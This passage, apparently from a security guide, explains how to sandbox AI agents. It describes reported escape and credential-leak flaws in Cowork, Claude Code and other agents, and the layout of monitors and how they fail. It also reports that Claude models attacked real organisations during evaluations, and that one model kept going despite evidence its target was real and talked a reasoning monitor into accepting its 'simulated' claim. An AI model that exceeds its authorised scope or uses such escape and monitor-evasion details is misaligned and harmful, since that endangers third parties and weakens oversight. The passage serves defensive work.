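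The researchers estimate that this affected about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally (The Hacker News, *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM*, 2026). They argue that installing the latest Linux fix isn't enough, because another flaw of the same kind will always follow. They want Cowork to share only the connected folders, or at least to make the shared disk read-only. Sharing only the connected folders is much better, because an agent could still read every key on a read-only disk.

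Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix because, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), it considered the flaw a Linux problem that adopting the Linux fix would resolve. That is true of this particular flaw, but Anthropic decided how much of the Mac to share with the guest, and that decision let a problem inside the guest affect the whole computer.

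In May, Anthropic had written that, apart from the chosen folder and a settings folder, "nothing else on the host is visible". This described Cowork's first version, so the sharing may have changed later. The statement may also have been accurate in a narrow sense, because the agent's ordinary account in the guest couldn't see the rest of the disk. The same article says the design should limit even a compromised Claude to the workspace folder, but SharedRoot contradicts that for the version the researchers tested.

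A test from inside the virtual machine could easily have missed the mistake, because the agent's account would have found only the expected folder. The mistake is visible in the host's list of what it shares with the virtual machine, which should match the folders the user selected.

Cowork moved to the cloud before the disclosure. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026) reported the new default on 7 July, describing it as a way to start work on one device and follow it on another. The move is therefore weak evidence of a response to SharedRoot, though it avoided the problem for most new tasks. In July, users could still switch back to local execution, and The Hacker News reported that those who did were still exposed.

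According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new tasks on individual plans have had to run in the cloud since 6 October. When such a task needs a file from a connected folder, Claude fetches a copy of only that file. Tasks that users started locally before that date stay on their computers, and Anthropic still supports local execution for companies that already used it. The list of shared folders is still just as important for those companies.

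### Settings and start-up

A project folder can contain settings for the agent as well as files to work on. Some settings list commands that the agent's software runs automatically, for example to tidy the code after each edit. This is convenient in a developer's own project, but in a stranger's project it means the software runs commands that the stranger chose.

Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a folder. But between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that made Claude Code act on a project's contents before the user had answered. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes one as a bug in the trust prompt that could let a project's code run as soon as someone started Claude Code in its folder. The security company Check Point found that project settings could also put the user's API key, a password that a program uses, at risk before the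 user consented. In a shared workspace, one stolen key could also expose colleagues' files.

Anthropic made the same kind of repair in each case, delaying both the reading and the running of project settings until the user agrees. A safe start-up follows this order:

1. Load the built-in settings, the administrator's and the user's own, all from places that the project can't change.
2. Show the trust prompt before interpreting anything in the project.
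3. If the user agrees, read the project's settings.
4. Apply those that keep or tighten the existing limits, and refuse those that loosen them.
5. Start any programs that the settings name, inside the sandbox.

The usual mistake is to read a project's settings before the user has answered the trust prompt, because another part of the program needs them. The mistake is visible when a new program starts or a network connection opens while the prompt is still on the screen. Anthropic advises being as cautious about opening a project, loading its settings or accepting a connection from the same computer as about a request from the internet.

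Step 4 goes beyond Anthropic's fix because a trust prompt is still an approval prompt, and people who want to start work will usually say yes. *Tracekit Box* applies a similar rule when another program requests a sandbox. The operator sets the limits in advance, and the program can request less access but never more. OpenAI makes an unanswered prompt less of a problem by sometimes starting Codex in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

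An approval can also become outdated. A developer who approved a project in March may download new settings with a colleague's changes in April. It seems sensible to store a fingerprint of the settings with the approval and to ask again when the settings change.

#### Protecting settings from the agent

After start-up, the agent may be able to edit the settings. NVIDIA's rule against this is stricter than an ordinary limit on files because no approval can override it, and only the user can change the settings, by hand. NVIDIA points out that a harmful setting in a shared project can affect everyone who later downloads the project.

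Codex keeps the version-control folder and two settings folders read-only inside an otherwise writable project. OpenAI's documentation describes this protection for the settings folders only where they already exist, so a cautious team could create them before the agent starts. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* blocks changes to terminal start-up files, login settings and version-control hooks (scripts that run automatically), and users can't turn this protection off.

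But lists of protected files are never complete. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes seven flaws that Pillar Security found in Cursor, Codex and two Google products. In many of them, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program on the host later acted on it. Pillar also found lists that allowed "safe" commands regardless of what they were asked to do, and powerful host services that could be reached from inside the sandbox. Cursor and OpenAI have released fixes, but Google judged the two flaws in its Antigravity editor hard to exploit and left them unpatched.

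The agent can therefore affect every program on the host that later uses its files. A team can't make all those files read-only, because writing code and tests is the agent's job. But the team can run the tests inside the sandbox and have someone review the changes before anything on the host uses them. *Tracekit Box* requires separate consent for changes to files that affect automation or the next run. NVIDIA advises never giving an agent write access to a folder from which another program later runs code.

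The mistake often shows up late, when a code editor or version-control tool on the host runs a command that nobody requested. The agent's session may have ended by then, so its log may not contain the command.

### The virtual machine's image and its manager

A virtual machine starts from an image, a file that holds the contents of its disk. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that several versions of Claude Desktop checked only that Cowork's image existed and had the expected version marker. A program already running under the user's account on the Mac could therefore alter the image, and its changes would take effect every time the virtual machine started. The program would also gain access to the virtual machine's shared folders.

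Such a program can usually read the user's files already, so the flaw mainly gives it a place to hide. A company's security software can't look inside the virtual machine. Anything hidden there could also interfere with the agent's later work.

The remedy is to compute a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with a trusted value just before each start. Someone who could replace the image could probably also replace a hash stored next to it, so the trusted value belongs in signed software. *Tracekit Box* builds the expected hashes of its kernel and Firecracker into its own program, and installs neither if they don't match. It checks these files when it downloads them, whereas NVD emphasises checking at the moment of use. The image also has to be read-only, because normal use would otherwise change its hash. Tracekit Box keeps temporary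 changes to the system disk in memory and discards them at the end.

This mistake is easy to demonstrate. If someone changes one unimportant byte in a copy of the image and the virtual machine starts without an error, the software isn't checking the contents.

#### Services that trust their callers

Some program on the host has to start the virtual machine and pass commands to it, and on Windows, Cowork uses a background service to do this. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the service checked whether its caller was an Anthropic program, but passed on some of the caller's settings without examining them. Researchers at the security company Armadin got the service to run commands inside the virtual machine with full administrator rights and without the usual network limits.

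Anthropic didn't consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. The researchers did start from the host, so they haven't shown that an agent could break out of the virtual machine. But local MCP servers also run on the host, so a hostile one would already have the access the attack requires.

The service made its main decision from the caller's identity, which is like a bank clerk who checks a customer's passport and then pays out from any account the customer names. A safer service works in this order:

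1. Check which program is calling.
2. Find the session that belongs to that caller.
3. Take the account, folders and network limits from the service's own record of the session.
4. Refuse the request if it names another session or asks for wider limits.

The mistake shows when a valid caller asks for someone else's session or unrestricted network access and gets it. Logs can also show it if they record the limits each command actually received, not only the limits the product normally applies.

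### Credentials

Secrets in plain text were one of the four failures NVIDIA's testers saw most often. They found tokens in project files, command histories and environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to every program it starts. Putting a secret in an environment variable is normal on a server that runs only the company's own code, but an agent that can run commands can read the variable.

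Even where network limits stopped the agent from sending secrets out directly, the testers could often persuade it to reveal them in the chat. Secrets can therefore leave the sandbox through the agent's replies, a route that a team can't close.

#### Keeping the key on the host

The simplest safe design is to have a program outside the sandbox do whatever needs the credentials. In cloud sessions of Cowork, for example, Anthropic's servers contact connected services such as a mailbox, and the credentials for those services never enter the sandbox. Codex's cloud version instead removes secrets after the set-up stage, before the agent starts, which works as long as no set-up script has saved a copy.

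On a developer's laptop, the key is usually in a file. Claude Code's file-reading tool and its sandboxed commands follow separate rules, so Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* recommends blocking the file in both sets of rules. A team can check for a missing rule by putting a fake password in the same folder and trying to read it with both the tool and a sandboxed command.

#### Short-lived tokens

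If the sandbox must hold a credential, the damage from a leak depends on how long the credential lasts and what it permits. A key that is valid for 90 days and leaks at a random moment stays useful for another 45 days on average, or 1,080 hours. An 8-hour token would stay useful for an average of 4 hours, 1/270 as long.

A program can do a lot of harm in four hours, so the token should also permit very little. NVIDIA recommends revoking each credential as soon as the task is complete. Keeping the token separate from the user's login helps too. For example, Anthropic can cancel the token of a single Cowork session without signing the user out everywhere else.

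#### Placeholders

The third method gives the sandbox a worthless substitute. In *Tracekit Box*, it works like this:

1. The user gives the real key to a program on the host and names the exact sites that may receive it.
2. The program refuses to start the sandbox if any project file contains the key. Otherwise it gives the sandbox a random placeholder.
3. The agent uses the placeholder like a normal key, and its request goes to a proxy on the host.
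4. If the request is for one of the named sites and the placeholder is in the expected field, the proxy replaces it with the real key.
5. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. It also removes the real key from replies, in case a site repeats it.

A placeholder keeps the key from leaking but doesn't stop the agent from using it. If the key permits deleting customers' orders, the proxy will add it to the agent's request to delete them. Placeholders therefore work best with keys that permit very little.

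The proxy also has to decrypt traffic to the named sites, which makes it another sensitive custom component. Tracekit Box limits the proxy's certificate to those sites, so it can't be used to read traffic to others. Its developers report that all 13 end-to-end checks passed, and that automatic tests with malformed input found nine flaws across the system, all of which they fixed. Finding nine flaws in a new program is a good reason to run such tests, but an outside attacker might still find more.

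Teams may not need to write this proxy. Varlock, a tool for managing secrets, lists microsandbox, Anthropic's sandbox software and Docker's sandboxes among the agent sandboxes that already handle credentials at the network boundary. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar replacement. The comparison table in *Tracekit Box* shows none of the other agent sandboxes it covers as keeping keys out, but that seems outdated.

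Docker lets real tokens into the sandbox in some cases, which are worth checking for before relying on it. One setting passes login tokens in, and some third-party agents store a token there when the user logs in from inside. An experimental feature replaces the placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in a request. This is more flexible than Tracekit Box's single field, but the key can end up in more places.

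Docker can also connect the sandbox to the host's SSH agent, a conventional program, not an AI agent, that holds login keys and signs requests with them. Code in the sandbox can get signatures from this program but can't copy the keys. But while the connection is open, that code could log in to any server that accepts one of the keys and that the network rules allow.

### An inventory of connections

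A team can list every connection in one table and use it to decide what to review first. The example covers a coding agent in a virtual machine on a developer's laptop, with one writable project folder. Its rows are ordered by a judgment of where an hour of review would probably prevent the most harm. The hypervisor comes last even though its failure would expose the whole computer, because its developers and many outsiders have already tested it.

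The list should also include small conveniences. For example, Docker can let a sandbox read images from the host's clipboard when the user pastes, but this is off by default.

| Priority | Connection | What a failure could expose | Who usually wrote it | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of shared folders | Every file the user can open | The product's developers and the user | The sharing software often well, the list itself rarely |
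| 2 | Local MCP servers | Everything the user can do on the host | Many different authors | Varies widely, often hardly at all |
| 3 | Files that host programs run later | Everything the user can do on the host | The agent | Not at all until someone reviews them |
| 4 | Project settings at start-up | Commands on the host; API keys | The product's developers wrote the loader, and strangers may have written the settings | Outside researchers have found several flaws |
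| 5 | Credential proxy | The real keys | The product's developers or the team | Mostly by its own developers |
| 6 | Service that manages the virtual machine | The virtual machine, its network limits and shared folders | The product's developers | Little; Armadin found unchecked settings in Cowork's |
| 7 | Network proxy | Any data in the sandbox | The product's developers or the team | Better if many products use it |
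| 8 | Virtual machine image | Later sessions and shared folders | A Linux distribution, then the product's developers | The contents widely, the integrity check often not |
| 9 | Forwarded SSH agent | Use of the login keys, but not copies | Established developers; the forwarding may be custom | The signing program well, the forwarding less |
| 10 | Clipboard | Whatever the user last copied | The product's developers | Little, but easy to switch off |
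| 11 | Hypervisor and emulated devices | The whole computer | Established developers | Best of all, if the team installs updates |

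## Checking that the sandbox works before and during use

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while being tested on their hacking skills. A testing partner, Irregular, supplied the test environments, and Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. No hypervisor, filter or proxy failed, and a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* explains that the models did not "escape". The intended design was sound, but nobody had checked that the running environment matched it.

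### What Anthropic's review found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its package-server incident. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in six runs. In four of those runs, Claude attacked the same organisation. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, so a team can't count on victims to alert it.

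Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The total covers runs in which Claude might have got online, not just those with an open connection, so this rate doesn't measure how often an open connection leads to harm.

The search also missed a group of runs that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August, while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident dated from January and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

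Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

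Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than model failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. But it still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

### Checks before each run

A sandbox is ready when the team has watched forbidden actions fail in the same environment the agent will use. Anthropic now follows a set of practices for hacking tests, and asks every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do the same. Most of these practices also suit an ordinary agent that works unattended.

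#### Confirm that forbidden connections fail

Under Anthropic's practices, the sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection leads to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside. Someone must verify this before every evaluation. Reading the settings isn't enough, because they describe what should happen. A practical test could go like this:

1. Start the sandbox exactly as for a real run, and run the test under the agent's own account.
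2. Try to contact a test server on the internet that the team controls, both by name and by numeric address, and both through the proxy and around it.
3. Try to contact the host, the company's internal network and any neighbouring sandboxes.
4. Try to read a fake password stored outside the shared folder, and to change a file there.
5. Make one connection that the rules permit.
6. Start the agent only if every result is as expected.

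Step 5 guards against a false pass. If the test program is broken, every forbidden connection fails, and the sandbox appears to work even if it doesn't. For the same reason, the team should confirm from another machine that the test server is running.

Adding a 30-second test to every 10-hour run lengthens each run by less than 0.1%. Testing less often can leave many runs without working isolation. If a service starts 200 runs a day and someone opens the network by mistake just after a weekly test, about 1,400 runs will have an open connection before the next test.

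#### Compare the settings with the policy

A connection test covers only the destinations someone thought to try. The team should therefore also write down the intended policy, including shared folders, permitted domains and credentials. They should compare it with the settings in force on the host, and any difference should stop the run.

The July incidents involved a partner's environments, but Anthropic also examined its own recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

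It is easy to check the wrong part of a sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined a microVM product whose monitor runs as 33 threads (parts of one program that run side by side). The main thread had no seccomp filter, but the other 32 did. Anyone who checked only the main thread would have concluded that the monitor didn't use seccomp. In a different product, the same shortcut could miss a thread that has no filter.

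When two organisations share the work, each can assume that the other has blocked network access. It seems safest for the organisation that relies on the isolation to run the test itself, even if its partner has already done so.

#### Check the instructions and the task

Anthropic's practices also require each prompt to state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. Partners should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If someone has left the network open, the instruction is still correct, but a claim that the network is closed would be false and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

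Clear instructions help with some models more than others. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, mostly carried on despite clearer signs that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clear instructions take almost no effort, but they can't replace a closed network.

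Partners should also confirm that the agent can complete the task within its limits. If a target is offline, agents often look for another way to succeed. This can also happen in everyday work, such as when a developer asks an agent to make a test pass but the sandbox blocks a server the test needs.

#### Attack the sandbox under supervision

Anthropic asks partners to have the model they are testing attack the sandbox before evaluations begin. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the model closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

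The second sandbox matters because an agent that succeeds in the test has escaped the first one. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, US agencies likewise advise using AI systems for such tests only where their actions couldn't harm critical systems.

Anthropic recommends testing at length because evaluations may involve thousands of runs. If a model fails to escape in 300 attempts, its true success rate is probably below 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean about 50 escapes in 5,000 runs. To be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than one escape in 5,000 runs, a team would need about 15,000 failed attempts. Few teams can run that many, so attack tests are better for finding flaws than for proving that none remain.

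*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies, including ASD's ACSC, in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. People who know the system should therefore attack it too.

#### Patch on a schedule

A team should record which version of each component is running and set a deadline for installing updates. The product's name and version may not show whether a fix is installed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the normal installation of one container product included the fixes for the 2025 runc flaws. An operator who instead installed runc from Ubuntu's archive would not get them, because Ubuntu had judged the changes too intrusive for its older version. After each update, the team should repeat the connection test in case the update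 changed a setting.

#### Start each session clean

The US agencies recommend single-use machines where possible, so that nothing an agent leaves behind affects the next run. But a new machine can still load material from earlier runs. Anthropic points out that an agent's memory, standing instructions, shared folders and saved state can all outlast a session. If a hidden instruction gets into one of these, the agent reads it again every time it starts. A team can test for leftovers by planting a harmless marker in each place and checking whether it is still there in the next session.

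Deleting every machine also deletes evidence. The agencies recommend preserving environments to the extent an investigation requires, so a sensible rule is to delete the machine after a normal session and freeze it after an alarm.

### Monitoring and stopping an agent

#### How isolation hides the agent

The virtual machine that isolates Claude in Cowork also keeps out companies' security software, and the event logs that administrators can export only partly make up for this.

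If a company collects these logs every 15 minutes and an agent acts every 5 seconds, the agent can take 180 actions before anyone could notice the first. Logs can also fail to reveal an attack. If hidden text leads an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, although this adds delay and doesn't catch everything.

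A team can recover much of the lost visibility by monitoring from several places.

| Where the monitor runs | What it can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the virtual machine | Programs, commands and file changes | Anything, if the agent takes over the guest's kernel and falsifies the records |
| In the agent loop | Each tool call and the model's stated reasons | What a program does after the agent has started it |
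| At the network proxy | Destinations, amounts of data and, with decryption, contents | Damage that doesn't involve the network |
| On the host | Start-up, shutdown, processor and memory use | Individual commands inside the guest |

The six agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with system logs, and say agents should have no write access to those logs. Teams should therefore copy records out of a virtual machine as soon as possible. They can test this by telling an agent to delete its log and checking whether the outside copy survives.

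#### Monitors that make the agent's mistake

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the July incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, caught such behaviour reliably. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. A new type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

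This kind of persuasion can't affect a simple rule about network traffic. If the run is supposed to be offline, any connection to the internet is a violation, whatever the model believes. The US agencies also suggest canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches something it shouldn't. For example, a decoy password can open an empty account that alerts the team whenever someone logs in.

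Monitoring matters most when the agent needs the internet, because a test for forbidden connections can't detect misuse of permitted ones. In one evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access, and in a small number of runs they used it against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

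#### Stopping in time

An alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it. When Anthropic's new classifier detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The US agencies recommend shutdown rules for monitor failures as well as for bad behaviour, so an agent that depends on a monitor should stop if the monitor fails.

Stopping the agent loop may not stop everything the agent has started. A team can test this with a harmless task that starts a background program, schedules a job for later and receives a temporary credential. After someone presses stop, all three should be gone or useless. Before restarting agents after an incident, the agencies advise checking that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown controls all work.

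### Why layers should fail separately

Two apparent safeguards can share a weakness, as happened when the models falsely believed they were offline. Anthropic's prompt and its confidence in the network settings were both based on the same misunderstanding, so the prompt added no protection when the settings were wrong.

A cause that disables two safeguards at once can matter more than how often each fails by itself, as with OpenAI's two layers of network control. For example, if a network rule and a monitor each fail in 5% of cases and the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.25% of cases.

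Now suppose that a fifth of each control's failures have a cause that disables both, such as an error in a list of permitted sites that both use. This happens in 1% of cases. Each control also fails for its own reasons in about 4% of cases, so the combined rate is

0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0116, or about 1.2%.

That is almost five times the rate for independent failures. The same calculation can compare two ways of improving the design.

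| Controls, each failing 5% of the time | All fail together |
|---|---|
| One control | 5% |
| Two, fully independent | 0.25% |
| Two, with a fifth of failures shared | 1.16% |
| Three, with the same fifth shared by all | 1.01% |
| Two, with only a tenth of failures shared | 0.70% |

Adding a third control with the same weakness barely reduces the risk, while halving the shared failures cuts it by about 40%. Using a separate list for the monitor might therefore help more than buying another product.

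A team can find shared causes of failure by switching off one control at a time in a test environment and checking whether the others still work. For example, if someone disables the sandbox's own network rule, the outer firewall should still refuse the connection and the monitor should still raise an alarm. The team can also check whether any single account, file or person could disable both layers.

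The calculation treats failures as random, but configuration errors tend to persist. A monitor that misses one action may catch the next, whereas network access left open by mistake stays open in every run until someone closes it. Testing before each run stops one such error from affecting hundreds of runs.

### Can a score tell a good sandbox from a bad one?

Comparing sandboxes by score would be easier than testing each one. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of the controls in each layer from 0 to 4. A control scores 0 if it doesn't exist, 1 if a program can ignore it, 2 if software enforces it, 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if what it protects isn't in the sandbox. Another scale, from 0 to 3, rates how precise the control is.

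The project has scored 26 products. The table gives the strength scores for three of them: E2B (a hosted service that uses Firecracker), Claude Code running locally, and nono (a local sandbox). A dash means the product doesn't cover that layer.

| Layer | E2B | Claude Code | nono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4 | – | – |
| Files | 4 | 3 | 3 |
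| Network | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Control of destructive actions | – | 2 | 3 |
| Logs | 1 | 2 | 3 |

This is more informative than calling all three products "sandboxed". E2B has the strongest separation from the host, but code inside it can read any secrets the user supplies. The taxonomy is right that a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable keys gives a false sense of security.

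The scores are less reliable for judging a particular deployment. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Cowork's first version would probably have passed, since it had a virtual machine, a network proxy and credentials kept on the host, but files still left through an approved address. An environment designed to have no network would score 4 on the network layer even if someone had left the connection on, as happened in Anthropic's evaluations.

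For combinations of products, the taxonomy takes the higher score in each layer, which assumes that the stronger control covers every path. If one product hides a key from shell commands but another tool can still read it from a file, the lower score is more accurate.

*The AI escape is a red herring* praises the taxonomy but points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as an emergency stop or the replacement of stolen credentials, and that the score for logs does not reflect how quickly a warning reaches a person. Nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than tests, though the project provides a program for checking a real sandbox. The taxonomy is at version 1.0 and still awaiting community review.

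Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to give sandboxes an overall score, because operators care about different things. One of their tests took 14 system features linked to past attacks and counted how many a sandboxed program could still reach. The count was 11 for both a microVM product and an ordinary container product. But the two aren't necessarily equally dangerous, because the microVM has its own kernel while the container uses the host's.

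They also record "inconclusive" as a result separate from pass and fail. Teams should do the same in their own checks. If the network test couldn't run, the agent shouldn't start.

### What official guidance adds

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the US agencies' October document the federal government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes during AI tests. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which uses "super intelligence" where most people say AI, sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. One is to validate and secure the monitors themselves.

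The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents with little supervision, but the agencies say they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights the most useful assumption for designers: agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. On that assumption, an unnoticed open connection is an urgent fault.

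The document defines a "control incident" more narrowly than most teams need. The definition covers harmful actions that nobody instructed but excludes those that result from prompt injection, so the leak from Cowork would not count, although a team running Cowork would want to record it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims exposed. One practice does include coordination with affected parties, but that can't begin until somebody detects the incident.

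The six-agency guidance covers more kinds of deployment, from design to daily operation. It recommends overlapping controls, isolation, safe defaults, a way to roll back, and a gradual increase in autonomy. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a stricter limit than many companies follow. But it doesn't provide a test for an individual sandbox, and it says gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

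An official pass mark for sandboxes seems some way off. NIST is still adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among respondents to a NIST consultation that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* finds that respondents most often recommended minimal privileges, isolation and controls during operation, and regarded monitoring as essential but immature.

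Until better standards exist, a team can collect its own evidence. The US document distinguishes incidents from near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without causing one. An open connection caught by a pre-run test seems to be a near-miss and is worth recording. If the test finds an open connection in 3 of 600 starts, the network settings are wrong about 0.5% of the time, and the team can use that figure in its calculations instead of an invented 5%.
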